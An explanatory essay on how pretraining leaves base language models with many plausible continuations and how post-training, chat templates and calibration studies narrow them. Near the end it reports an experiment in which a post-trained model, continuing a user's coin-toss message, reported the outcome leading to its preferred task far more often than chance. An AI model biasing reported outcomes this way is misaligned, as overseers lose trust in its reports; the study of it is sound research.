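# Why pretrained language models continue prompts in many plausible ways, and how post-training narrows them

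## Pretrained models, prompts and post-training

A language model is a program that takes a piece of text and estimates what text comes next. Developers build one in two phases. In pretraining, they run the program on an enormous collection of web pages, books, papers and code, and adjust it until its estimates are good. In post-training, they adjust it again so that it continues a request with a useful reply. Pretraining alone does not produce that reply, as an example from OpenAI shows. In January 2022, the company was replacing GPT-3, the default model it offered to programmers, with InstructGPT. GPT-3 had only been pretrained, and InstructGPT was GPT-3 with post-training added. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) gives each model's continuation of the same prompt.

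The prompt was "Explain the moon landing to a 6 year old in a few sentences." GPT-3 continued with four more requests, asking for explanations of the theory of gravity, the theory of relativity, the big bang theory and evolution to a 6 year old. InstructGPT wrote that people went to the moon, took pictures of what they saw and sent them back to earth for everyone to see.

GPT-3's output is a rather good guess at how a document might continue, though it looks like a malfunction. Each line starts with the same verb as the prompt, keeps the six-year-old and picks another large scientific subject, and one repeats "in a few sentences". A line like the prompt could appear in a teacher's worksheet or a list of writing exercises, followed by another exercise, or at the top of a forum thread, followed by somebody's answer. The prompt doesn't indicate which kind of document it belongs to. Jan Leike,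 who then headed alignment research at OpenAI, described GPT-3's behaviour in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions*: "It's trying to guess a pattern if this was text on a random webpage." Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) observe in the InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, that predicting the next token on a webpage is a different training objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

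We can't tell how often GPT-3 did this from one output that OpenAI picked for an announcement. Leike also gave a Fortune journalist a slightly different version, in which the extra requests might concern climate change and the big bang (Kahn, 2022, *OpenAI says its making progress on “The Alignment Problem”*). These requests follow the same pattern on different topics, as one would expect if GPT-3 had many likely continuations of this kind and produced a different one each time, or if Leike was speaking from memory.

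### Tokens, probabilities and sampling

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, each of which is a word, a part of a word, a punctuation mark or a line break. The set of possible tokens, called the vocabulary, is fixed before training. Olmo 3, a family of models that the Allen Institute for AI released in late 2025 together with its training data and code, has a typical vocabulary of roughly 100,000 tokens. Its tokenizer is derived from OpenAI's cl100k (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*).

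Given any text, the model assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. These probabilities add up to 1 and form the probability distribution over the next token. A much simpler program then samples from this distribution, which means it draws one token at random according to the probabilities. A token with probability 0.3 is drawn about three times in ten. The program adds the drawn token to the end of the text, the model computes a new distribution for the longer text, and the cycle repeats until the program draws a special token that marks the end or the text reaches a length limit.

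Suppose that after the moon-landing prompt and a line break, a model gives "Explain" a probability of 0.30 and "People" 0.05, and spreads the remaining 0.65 over thousands of other tokens. If the model samples "Explain", the text now has two lines that begin with that word, so it looks more like a list, and by the end of the second request a third is even more likely. If it samples "People", most of the probability at the following steps goes to words that belong in an explanation. A single early token may therefore determine whether the model writes a list of requests or an answer on a given run.

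The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If "Explain" has probability 0.30, "the" after it 0.60, and "theory" after that 0.20, the probability of "Explain the theory" is 0.30 × 0.60 × 0.20 = 0.036. Each additional token multiplies this by another number below 1, so any particular long response is very improbable, including the best one. It is more informative to compare the total probabilities of different kinds of response, such as all answers and all lists of further requests.

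Users and developers can also change how tokens are sampled without changing the model. The most common control is temperature. At a temperature of 1, the software uses the model's probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures exaggerate the differences between them, and as the temperature approaches 0, the software picks the most likely token every time. Another control, top-p, restricts sampling to the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities reach a chosen total. Ettinger and colleagues evaluated their chat models at a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95, but set both to 1.0 during reinforcement learning. In the invented example, "Explain" is six times as likely as "People" at a temperature of 1, and about twenty times as likely at 0.6. Some of the sameness in a model's output can therefore come from the sampling settings, so a fair comparison of two models' variety has to use the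 same settings for both.

### From base model to chat model

A base model is a language model that has been pretrained but not post-trained. A chat model is a base model that developers have post-trained to reply to a user in turns. Nathan Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives a pair of outputs that complements OpenAI's. Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large base model from Meta, was given the unfinished sentence "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It correctly continued with George W. Bush, then went on to mention the governor of Florida, a senator from Arizona, an executive order, a deadline in a gambling law and some remarks about the calendar of 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained version of the same base model, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped. The base model also gave the wanted answer, but nothing led it to end the text there.

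Post-training usually starts with demonstrations, which are prompts paired with examples of the response the developer wants. For InstructGPT, people hired by OpenAI wrote them. In this step, called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model trains on the demonstrations by predicting the next token, as in pretraining. Only the text is different. As Lambert describes it, every example now has the form of a question and its answer. Training on thousands of these examples gives the model a great deal of evidence that a reply follows a request.

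A demonstration shows one acceptable response, but not which of two fluent answers is better or what to avoid. To provide that information, developers collect preference data by having raters compare two or more responses to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. In the InstructGPT recipe, OpenAI trained a separate reward model to predict the raters' choices, then used its scores in reinforcement learning to make the language model's own high-scoring responses more probable. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A later method, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model. Lambert stresses that both methods work on whole responses, whereas fine-tuning on demonstrations works token by token, and that both also show the model what to avoid.

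For some tasks, a program can replace the rater by comparing a solution's final number with the known answer or running generated code against tests. Reinforcement learning on such verifiable rewards is the newest of the usual post-training stages. Lambert dates the name to work on Tülu 3 in autumn 2024.

### The chat template

Demonstrations supply good answers and also train the model on a fixed layout, the chat template, which developers use for all of them. One marker opens the user's turn, and another closes it after the user's words. A third marker opens the assistant's turn, which contains the response and ends with a closing marker. The markers are special tokens that hardly ever occur in ordinary writing, and users of chat products do not normally see them. After this training, as Lambert puts it, developers can prompt the model with a specific sequence of tokens, and it answers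 as an assistant.

The template removes most of the ambiguity in the moon-landing prompt. When somebody types that sentence into a chat product, the software wraps it in the markers, and the model continues a text in which the user has finished and the assistant is about to begin. Another request would be a poor prediction there, because requests belong in the user's turn. Every demonstration also ends with a closing marker, so the model learns to give that token a high probability once an answer is complete, and the software stops when the token appears. Llama 3.1 405B Base had not learned to do this, so it continued past "George W. Bush".

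A chat model is therefore still a program that continues text, but both the text it continues and the probabilities it assigns have changed. An experiment that gives a base model a bare sentence and a chat model the same sentence wrapped in chat markers measures the combined effect of both changes. To isolate the effect of post-training, researchers have to give both models the same input, even though the markers may be rare or absent in the base model's training data.

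### A current recipe: Olmo 3

GPT-3 and InstructGPT are old, but developers still use these stages. Olmo 3 is a convenient example because the Allen Institute published the data and the intermediate models as well as the final ones. The table lists the stages for the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 Think, which writes out its reasoning before it answers.

| Stage | Training material | Amount |
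|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Web pages, academic PDFs, code | 5.9 trillion tokens |
| Midtraining | Mathematics, code, question answering, some instruction data | 100 billion tokens |
| Long-context extension | Long documents mixed with midtraining data | 50 billion tokens |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Prompts with reasoning and answers | 2.27 million examples |
| Preference training (DPO) | Pairs of better and worse responses | Pool of 200,000 prompts |
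| Reinforcement learning | Prompts with an automatic score | About 105,000 prompts |

The stages in the top three rows produce what Ettinger and colleagues call the base model. Midtraining deliberately includes instruction data and reasoning traces to prepare the model for the later stages. A recent base model has therefore already been trained on many requests paired with answers, so the line between predicting web text and being trained to respond is less clear than it was for GPT-3. If a 2025 base model often answers questions, the cause may be this midtraining data rather than text from the open web.

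Post-training also relies less on human raters than it once did. For Olmo 3 Think, other language models, chiefly QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, wrote much of the reasoning in the demonstrations. For the preference pairs, the developers took the preferred response from a large model, Qwen 3 32B, and the rejected one from a much smaller relative, Qwen 3 0.6B, assuming that the large model would generally do better. They used pairs because further fine-tuning on the large model's responses alone made Olmo 3 Think worse, while training on the same responses paired with worse ones improved it. In the reinforcement-learning stage, programs grade the mathematics, the code and the explicit formatting instructions, but another language model grades the open-ended chat on a scale from 0 to 1.

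Each stage of post-training pushes the model toward whatever that stage rewards, and a later stage can undo the effects of an earlier one. Ettinger and colleagues report scores for the larger, 32-billion-parameter Think model after each stage. On AlpacaEval, a chat benchmark that measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers, it scored 69.1 after training on demonstrations, 78.6 after preference training, 74.2 after reinforcement learning, and 69.1 after extended reinforcement learning. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, the corresponding scores were 83.9, 80.6, 89.0 and 93.8. Repeated runs of these two tests vary by about a point, so noise is unlikely to explain the changes.

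Other developers leave stages out or reorder them. According to Ettinger and colleagues, OpenThoughts3 and S1, two other open reasoning projects, used demonstrations alone. Ettinger and colleagues also trained a variant, Olmo 3 RL-Zero, by reinforcement learning directly on the base model. *Represented but misread* (2026), which compares open models stage by stage, reports that Apertus 1.5 8B, a Swiss open model, went through demonstrations, reinforcement learning, DPO and then a final alignment stage. Researchers also still use the standard order. *WildTrace* (2026) repeated all three stages on Olmo 3 7B with the released data to test methods that detect training data.

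### Two questions

GPT-3's list of requests raises two questions. The first is why a model that predicts text well would assign high probability to such a continuation when the user clearly wants an answer. The second is what has changed when such continuations stop appearing.

The requests may stop appearing for several reasons. Post-training may have made them rare but not impossible. A kind of response with a probability of one in a thousand will be absent from a hundred samples about 90 per cent of the time. The chat template may be suppressing them, in which case they could return without it. Or the training may have damaged the model's ability to produce them under any prompt. Neither a user who sees one good answer nor a researcher who reads only a handful of outputs can tell these cases apart.

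## Why next-token training keeps many continuations likely

In pretraining, the loss at each position in a document is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Measured in nats, the unit for natural logarithms, the loss is 0 if that probability was 1, 0.69 if it was 0.5, and 4.61 if it was 0.01. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce the average loss over all positions, which is called the cross-entropy loss.

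Although the program computes the loss one token at a time, it also applies to whole continuations. The chain rule, which multiplies token probabilities to give the probability of a text, becomes a sum when we take logarithms:

ln P(x₁, x₂, …, x_T) = ln P(x₁) + ln P(x₂ | x₁) + … + ln P(x_T | x₁, …, x_T₋₁)

For the invented continuation "Explain the theory" from earlier, the losses on the three tokens add up to 1.20 + 0.51 + 1.61 = 3.32 nats, which is the negative log of the probability of the whole continuation. Lowering the total loss on a document's tokens therefore raises the probability the model assigns to that document. The loss does not depend on whether a continuation helped anyone.

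### Where the loss is lowest

Let p(x) be the share of cases in which continuation x follows a given prompt in the training text, and q(x) the probability that the model gives it. The average loss is then

H(p, q) = −Σ p(x) ln q(x) = H(p) + KL(p ‖ q)

The first term on the right, H(p), is the entropy of the text, which measures how varied its continuations are and does not depend on the model. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the model to the text. It is zero when q equals p everywhere and positive otherwise, so the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) derives the loss in the opposite direction, starting with the aim of minimising this divergence and then dropping the entropy term because the model does not affect it.

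The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities q match the frequencies p of continuations in the training data. Moving a small amount of probability ε from continuation k to continuation j changes the loss by about ε × [p(k)/q(k) − p(j)/q(j)]. If the ratio p/q differs between any two continuations, moving a little probability to the one with the higher ratio lowers the loss. The ratios are all equal only when q matches p.

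As an invented example, suppose the moon-landing prompt is followed by more prompts 50 per cent of the time, an answer for a child 20 per cent, an answer for adults 20 per cent, and surrounding web-page text, such as a menu or a date, 10 per cent. The table gives the loss for a model that matches these frequencies and for a one-sided model that assigns a probability of 0.97 to the child's answer and 0.01 to each of the others.

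| Continuation | Frequency in the text | Loss, matching model | Loss, one-sided model |
|---|---|---|---|
| More prompts | 0.50 | 0.69 | 4.61 |
| Answer fit for a child | 0.20 | 1.61 | 0.03 |
| Answer pitched at adults | 0.20 | 1.61 | 4.61 |
| Surrounding web-page text | 0.10 | 2.30 | 4.61 |
| Average, weighted by frequency | | 1.22 | 3.69 |

A user would want the one-sided model, but it is a much worse predictor. Its loss is 1.58 nats lower when the child's answer appears but 3.91 nats higher when more prompts appear, which happens more often. Moving one percentage point of its probability from the child's answer to the list of prompts would cut its average loss by about 0.34 nats, so further pretraining would quickly shift it back toward lists. Spreading probability too evenly also increases the loss, but by far less. A model that gave each of the four kinds of continuation a probability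 of 0.25 would have an average loss of 1.39 nats.

GPT-3's training data may never have contained the exact sentence about the moon landing, in which case there are no continuation frequencies for the model to match. But a model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so what it learns from millions of other headings, questions and exercises also determines the probabilities it gives to continuations of this sentence.

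### The kind of document

The moon-landing prompt fits several kinds of document, so a good predictor should give each continuation its average probability across those kinds, weighted by how likely each kind is given the text so far. This is the hidden-context account of prompting. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives a version of it in which a prompt conditions a predictive model, as one conditions a probability distribution, and a well-built prompt makes the helpful continuations the most probable. The paper credits the general idea to earlier writers and extends it to the characters who speak in a document, as a later section discusses.

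A small change to the prompt can greatly change which continuations are likely. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the moon-landing sentence comes either from a question-and-answer page, with probability 0.30, or from a list of prompts, with probability 0.70. Someone then adds "Answer:", which is 20 times as likely at this point on a question-and-answer page as in a list of prompts. By Bayes' rule, the odds of a question-and-answer page rise from about 0.43 (0.30/0.70) to about 8.6, or a probability of about 0.90. An answer is now by far the most likely continuation, even though the model's parameters have not changed.

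Before post-training became standard, developers used this effect deliberately. Marks and colleagues recall a 2021 prompt made up of fourteen conversations with a helpful assistant, after which a base model would continue a fifteenth in the same manner. But the account describes the probabilities a good predictor should produce, and a network might roughly match them without containing anything like a list of document types.

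Better prediction removes only part of the spread over continuations. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, use the standard terms epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty for the part that can be removed and the part that remains. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, so more training data or a search for the missing fact can reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the input itself, such as a question with several valid answers or too little context, and training cannot remove it.

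A model's uncertainty about a little-known person's birthday comes from ignorance, since there is one correct date but nothing else about the person reveals it. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove under simplifying assumptions that if 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training data appear there exactly once, a base model should be expected to get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. More text about these people would help, but more text would not remove the spread after the moon-landing prompt. Even a model trained on every document ever written could not tell whether this copy of the sentence came from a worksheet or a forum. If answers for children and for adults remain equally common after "Answer:", even the best possible predictor has an average loss of 0.69 nats from not knowing which kind will follow.

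The boundary between the two also depends on the model. Kalai and colleagues give the example of "She lost it and was completely out of her mind" and "He lost it and was completely out of his mind". A trigram model predicts each word from only the previous two, which are "out of" in both sentences, so if the sentences are equally common it gets at least half of the endings wrong. The opening pronoun determines the ending, but for this model it is missing context. Similarly, a stronger model may use clues in a prompt that a weaker one can't, and so give an answer more often without any post-training.

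### Calibration as a test

If pretraining pulls probabilities toward frequencies, we should be able to measure the effect. It is hard to count what follows the moon-landing prompt on the web, but exam questions have known answers, so we can use them to test whether a model is calibrated. A model is calibrated if about 70 per cent of the answers it gives a probability of 0.7 are correct, and likewise at every other probability. Calibration is a weaker condition than matching the frequencies. As Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out, a model that gives every answer 0.7 and is right 70 per cent of the time is perfectly calibrated. Poor calibration would therefore be stronger evidence against frequency matching than good calibration would be for it.

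Kalai and colleagues give a short argument that the cross-entropy loss leads to a minimal form of calibration. They consider all the texts to which the model gives more than some threshold probability, multiply those probabilities by a common factor, and rescale the whole distribution to sum to 1. As the factor moves away from 1, the loss changes at a rate equal to the gap between how often the model produces such texts and how often they occur in the training data. If there is a gap, a slightly larger or smaller factor lowers the loss. A model trained to a minimum of the loss therefore has no gap, provided it is flexible enough to make this adjustment.

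OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares GPT-4's confidence with its accuracy on part of MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions. The pretrained model's confidence generally matched its accuracy, but the match was significantly worse after post-training. The comparison covers all of post-training, so it can't show which stage made the match worse.

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) tested calibration beyond multiple choice in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, running more than 650 evaluations of models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They gave base and post-trained models questions from two mathematics and two factual datasets and sampled 50 responses to each question at a temperature of 1. They grouped the responses by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as one answer, and used the largest group's share of the responses as the model's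 confidence. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, including those with a billion parameters or fewer. Many of the post-trained models were poorly calibrated and typically overconfident.

The theory behind this experiment also predicts an exception. To adjust its confidence in "Paris", a model has to shift probability from the first token onward, so it must be able to predict its answer before it writes anything. It usually can't make that prediction when it reasons at length before answering. Base models that reasoned first did become badly calibrated on mathematics, but they were underconfident. On school mathematics, the most common of the 50 answers was almost always right, though it made up only a modest share of the responses. Next-token training thus leads to calibration only under certain conditions, and part of the argument remains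 a conjecture that Nakkiran and colleagues support by experiment.

These results are good evidence that pretraining matches frequencies when the remaining uncertainty is about the answer. They are less direct evidence about the moon-landing prompt, where the kind of document is also uncertain. Nakkiran and colleagues removed that uncertainty by putting five worked examples before every question, which established that an answer came next and in what style.

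Two studies suggest that DPO and reinforcement learning damage calibration more than supervised fine-tuning does. Nakkiran and colleagues found that the base version of Mistral 7B and the version fine-tuned on demonstrations were better calibrated than the version that had also gone through DPO. This fits the theory, since fine-tuning on demonstrations still minimises cross-entropy and DPO does not. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports the same pattern for Qwen3 4B, with good calibration after supervised fine-tuning and worse calibration after reinforcement learning or DPO on identical data. However, its DPO training was rather crude, because the rejected response for two of the tasks was an empty string, unlike the preference data that developers normally use.

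Rewards for correct final answers can have the same effect. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards made Qwen3 8B more accurate and more confident, but its calibration error on a mathematics competition rose from 0.312 to 0.362. The model had already gone through post-training, which may be why the error was large at the start.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs*, found that the average gap between confidence and accuracy on MMLU after post-training was about 11 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B, 17 for Qwen2.5 14B and 24 for Gemma 3 27B. Where a post-trained Llama model and its base model chose the same option, their intermediate layers had nearly the same preferences, but the post-trained model was more confident at the end. They then used each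 base model to choose a single temperature for its post-trained version, which reduced the gaps to about 3, 2 and 5 points. Changing the temperature changes a model's confidence but not which option it ranks first, so most of the error came from the size of the probabilities.

Not every study finds a simple decline. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5 7B Instruct several kinds of further training on the same mathematics problems. After reinforcement learning, the model's confidence before it began to reason was worse than chance at predicting which problems it would solve, but its confidence in its finished solutions was useful. A vote among the most confident tenth of those solutions was right 62.8 per cent of the time, compared with 57.4 per cent for a vote among all of them. After fine-tuning on worked solutions, the same selection lowered accuracy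 from 59.8 to 54.4 per cent. These results don't contradict the other studies, because Li and colleagues tested whether the model was more confident in right answers than in wrong ones, which can be true even of an overconfident model. They started from a post-trained model, so their results can't show what the first round of post-training did.

Little evidence is available on how well calibrated the newest commercial models are. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports on nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any of them.

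### Imperfect fit, long outputs and temperature

No real model reaches the minimum of the loss. Kalai and colleagues note that a perfect match would take a prohibitive amount of training data, and small mismatches grow when a model writes at length. The model was trained to predict from real text, but as it writes, it increasingly predicts from its own output, where an odd token makes the next prediction harder. In *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models*, Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2019) observed the effect in GPT-2 and an older type of network. The entropy of each generated word rose as the output grew longer, whereas a perfectly calibrated model's entropy would have stayed level.

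This problem persists in larger models. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, gave base models of up to 72 billion parameters the openings of Wikipedia passages, stories and programming solutions. They compared the entropy of the models' continuations with the models' loss on the human ones, which should be equal. The entropy was higher, and the gap widened as the continuations got longer. The gap shrank with scale faster on code than on prose, where a tenfold reduction could take roughly ten billion times as much data. Cao and colleagues suspect that rare tokens make the model's continuations go wrong, and prose has more of these tokens. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) proves that in the worst case even a very small excess loss allows a large gap once the output is long.

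Some of the variety in a base model's long outputs is therefore accumulated error, and removing it would not hurt the user. But Cao and colleagues found that lowering the temperature and instruction tuning both reduced entropy while raising the loss on human text. These methods therefore also took some probability away from text that people actually write.

A lower temperature doesn't favour the helpful answer either. If we treat the four continuations in the invented example as single tokens, a temperature of 0.6 raises the list of prompts from 0.50 to about 0.67 and lowers each kind of answer from 0.20 to about 0.14. A lower temperature therefore helps users only when the answer they want is already the most common one.

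### The objective-mismatch argument

Ouyang and colleagues call the language-modelling objective "misaligned" with following instructions. Chaudhari and colleagues call this an objective mismatch, because training captures the statistics of language while the user has a particular goal. In the invented example, the mismatch is the difference between 1.22 and 3.69 nats. A larger model or more data would not remove it, since the spread comes from missing context. Kalai and colleagues describe a further conflict, in which a model that always replied "I don't know" would make no false claims but would predict text very badly. Their analysis implies that a base model can avoid errors on arbitrary facts only by giving up calibration.

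Chaudhari and colleagues argue that for many tasks, such as answering a request for something funny, nobody can write the user's goal down as a formula. This makes it hard to train on that goal from the start rather than on next-token prediction. Demonstrations and preference data don't require a formula, but both need a model that can already write.

Marks and colleagues agree that developers don't ultimately want a predictor, but they defend prediction as a first stage because accurate prediction requires abilities that an assistant needs. To continue a worked solution to 347 × 28 correctly, a model must be able to do long multiplication, and to continue the record of a chess game, it needs the rules of chess. Chaudhari and colleagues likewise credit pretraining with broad common-sense knowledge and a strong ability to follow patterns.

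The two positions are compatible, because the criticism is about which continuations are likely and the defence is about which ones the model can produce. The defence is stronger when the wanted response is already fairly probable before post-training starts. In the invented example, the child's answer already has a probability of 0.20, so post-training has to make it about five times as likely. A response that people rarely write, such as plainly admitting to not knowing somebody's birthday, would start with a much lower probability, and post-training would have to raise it by a larger factor.

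## What base models write when they are given a request

*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) describes four recurring types of unhelpful output from a base model given a bare request: the model repeats the question, writes extra questions, adds background to the question, or answers it incoherently or unhelpfully. The requests that GPT-3 added to the moon-landing prompt are examples of extra questions. Repetition is also easy to explain, because a forum page often prints a question both as its title and at the top of the post. Added background would suit an advice column, where several sentences about the reader's situation may come before any answer.

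*GPT-3: Using Fiction to Demonstrate How Prompts Impact Output Quality*, a blog post by an early user of GPT-3, contains a small batch of outputs published without picking the best ones. The user prompted the model with an introductory line, the made-up title "They Come From The Earth", and a made-up author. After the line "Here is an award winning short story:", three of the five stories began by repeating the title as a sentence. After a line that mentioned fanfiction.net, one story began with "[I found this story here .]", which looks like a reposter's note with the link missing.

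In 4 of 24 tries (17 per cent), GPT-3 wrote something other than a story, such as a summary or a copyright notice. A title and an author's name often appear next to a summary on a bookseller's page, or next to a copyright notice at the front of a book. With so few tries, the true rate could be anywhere from about 5 to 37 per cent. These prompts explicitly introduced a story. A bare request contains fewer clues about what should come next, so the rate for one may well be higher.

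If the prompt is laid out as a conversation, the model may continue past the answer and write the user's next message too. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic asked models, inside a dialogue, to complete a sentence without saying anything toxic. The models completed the sentence and then added a reply from the human, typically "Thanks! This looks great!" This is accurate prediction, because the human does speak next in a transcript. But the friendly replies lowered the toxicity scores more than the methods being tested did, so Askell and colleagues had to block the tokens that would start another human turn.

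### Likely answers that are wrong

A continuation can be an answer and still be false, because people often write false things. The TruthfulQA benchmark tests for this with questions that many people get wrong. Askell and colleagues describe it as a dataset built so that larger models would do worse. For example, many web pages repeat the myth that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. A larger model predicts those pages better, so if the prompt is a question about knuckle cracking and arthritis, it may give the myth a higher probability than a smaller model does.

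Askell and colleagues scored their models by the probability of each listed answer, so their results don't show what the models would have written freely. When they put other TruthfulQA questions and answers in the prompt, the scores rose significantly, and by much more than with a general prompt about a helpful assistant. They concluded that such errors are not a difficult problem on their own. The models could apparently favour many of the true answers once the examples showed what kind of text this was, though they may also have learned from the examples that the popular answer is usually wrong.

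Base models have the same problem with code. Marks and colleagues note that these models can write high-quality code but often write something worse, because good code isn't always the most probable continuation. OpenAI's 2021 paper on Codex, its model for writing programs, reported that the model tended to write flawed code when the prompt contained flawed code. On the hidden-context account, a bug in the prompt is evidence that the file's author makes mistakes, so an accurate continuation contains more of them.

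The model may also have to supply a detail when many details would fit. One of GPT-3's stories opened with a remark about monsters in the woods, "Attributed to Billy Blankenship, Spring Hill, Tennessee, 1976". A name has to follow "Attributed to", and thousands of names, towns and years would fit about equally well. An invented detail does no harm in a horror story, but in a biography the same process produces a false fact, as with the birthdays that Kalai and colleagues analysed.

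### A request for a poem about cats

These outputs all came from base models or models with little further training. In 2026, Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6, a post-trained model from Anthropic, the sentence "Please write me a poem about cats" without chat formatting.

The model added a full stop, closed the quotation marks and brackets around the sentence, and then wrote the settings from the end of a Jupyter notebook, a file that mixes code with notes, instead of a poem. The settings include the programming language (Python), its version (3.12.7), the file extension (.py) and the version of the notebook format (4.2). The output ends with the file's last closing bracket.

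Marks and colleagues think the model treated the sentence as a field in the notebook's metadata. The punctuation suggests a slightly more specific reading, because the model closed two sets of quotation marks, one inside the other, as it would if the sentence were in a line of Python code stored as text in the notebook file. Programmers write lines like this when they send a request to a language model from a notebook. If the line is the last one in the notebook, the settings come next in the file.

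Claude Opus 4.6 continued the request as part of a document even though it had gone through all of Anthropic's post-training. The helpful reply depends heavily on the chat template. One output isn't enough to tell how often a bare request leads to a notebook, a poem or something else. Marks and colleagues say only that, in their experience, post-trained models' continuations outside a chat look very similar to those of base models.

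The chat template doesn't guarantee an assistant's reply either. When a user's whole message was `{prompt}`, Claude Opus 4.5 replied with the rest of a Python script that calls Anthropic's service. In such scripts, `{prompt}` marks where the user's message will go, so the chat markers around it looked like part of the code.

Some effects of post-training reach beyond the assistant's turn. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the start of a list of instructions for making anthrax, with no chat formatting, and it changed the subject every time. They also had it continue a user's message that was about to report a coin toss. If the coin landed heads, the model would solve a problem about dice, and if it landed tails, the model would write a program for poisoning a city's water. The model continued with "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. Across 50 versions of the test,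 Sonnet 4.5 gave a substantially higher probability to the outcome that led to its preferred task, while its base model typically gave each outcome about 50 per cent.

### How far a prompt alone narrows the output

The fourteen-conversation prompt mentioned earlier, which gets a base model to imitate an assistant, comes from Askell and colleagues. Two of them wrote its 4,600 words without much planning, before they built any of their tests. The assistant in the conversations is always polite, helpful and accurate.

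They tested the prompt on models with up to 52 billion parameters, using about 200 requests, each with a better and a worse response. With the prompt, the models favoured the better response more often, including on requests for help with something harmful, even though the assistant never refuses anything in the prompt's fourteen conversations. A few examples of a polite, accurate assistant had apparently also made other behaviour typical of such a character more likely. In a separate test without the prompt, larger models wrote more toxic continuations than smaller ones. Adding the prompt reduced toxicity, most of all in the larger models.

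A single example conversation may have been enough for most of this benefit. When people compared two copies of the 52-billion-parameter model, one prompted with a single conversation and the other with all fourteen, they preferred the single-conversation copy 47 per cent of the time. For the next model down, the figure was 44 per cent. The difference may be small because one conversation already establishes that the text is a dialogue with an assistant. However, the raters could have missed subtler benefits of the longer prompt. They had trouble telling the 52-billion-parameter model from one a quarter of its size, which Askell and colleagues attributed to the raters' limited training and their incentive to finish quickly.

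Askell and colleagues did not include a model with no prompt in these comparisons because they expected it would be very unlikely to keep to a dialogue format or stop in the right place. The comparisons therefore show how much different prompts help relative to each other, but not how often the model would have failed without one.

Prompted models still made up information in conversation, even though honesty was the category in which they did best on the written comparisons. Askell and colleagues also worried that a prompted model would imitate an honest expert without being honest about itself, for example by implying that it could book a flight. Text that people wrote before the model existed can't describe what that model can do.

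The prompt made smaller models worse on two tests of writing Python functions, but the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did noticeably better with it. The format for these tests had the assistant say that it had already tested the function it was about to write, which should make correct code a more likely continuation. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, changes in spacing and punctuation affected the scores much more than the prompt did. Askell and colleagues had hoped the prompt would make the models less sensitive to such details, but it did not.

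Simpler prompts can also work. Lin and colleagues found that base models consistently responded to a template with headings for the question and the answer, and that a few plain examples reduced repetition and irrelevant text. Three carefully styled examples, described in a later section, improved the results further.

A prompt narrows a model's output only while it is in the context. Askell and colleagues use a list of numbers to show how this differs from training. A model with the numbers 1 to 63 in its prompt gives 64 a very high probability of coming next. A model fine-tuned on the same list does not give 64 a high probability at the start of a new text, though it soon predicts the next number if the counting continues. To keep the effect of the fourteen conversations without including them in the prompt, they used a method they call context distillation. They trained the model to reproduce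 the probabilities it had given with the prompt, by minimising the KL divergence between the two distributions. Raters preferred the prompted model to the distilled one only about 53 per cent of the time, so training had put most of the prompt's noticeable effect into the model's parameters.

### Base models since GPT-3

GPT-3 learned from text written before chatbots like ChatGPT existed. Newer pretraining data includes descriptions of these chatbots and conversations with them. Marks and colleagues say that information about earlier chatbots seems to influence the characters that current assistants present. A base model trained on such text can assign some probability to an assistant's reply even though no one has deliberately trained it to be an assistant.

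Developers also add such material on purpose. More than a quarter of Olmo 3's midtraining mix is instruction data (6.1 per cent), reasoning traces (8.3 per cent), and synthetic questions and answers (13.9 per cent). The instruction data alone has about 16 million documents, roughly seven times the number of examples later used for supervised fine-tuning of the 7-billion-parameter Think model. Other companies' chat models, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, generated some of the reasoning traces.

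Instruction data makes up only about 0.1 per cent of the tokens in Olmo 3's pretraining and midtraining, but it comes near the end. Ettinger and colleagues cite research suggesting that models memorise most strongly at that point. About two thirds of the data in the long-context stage that follows is also midtraining data.

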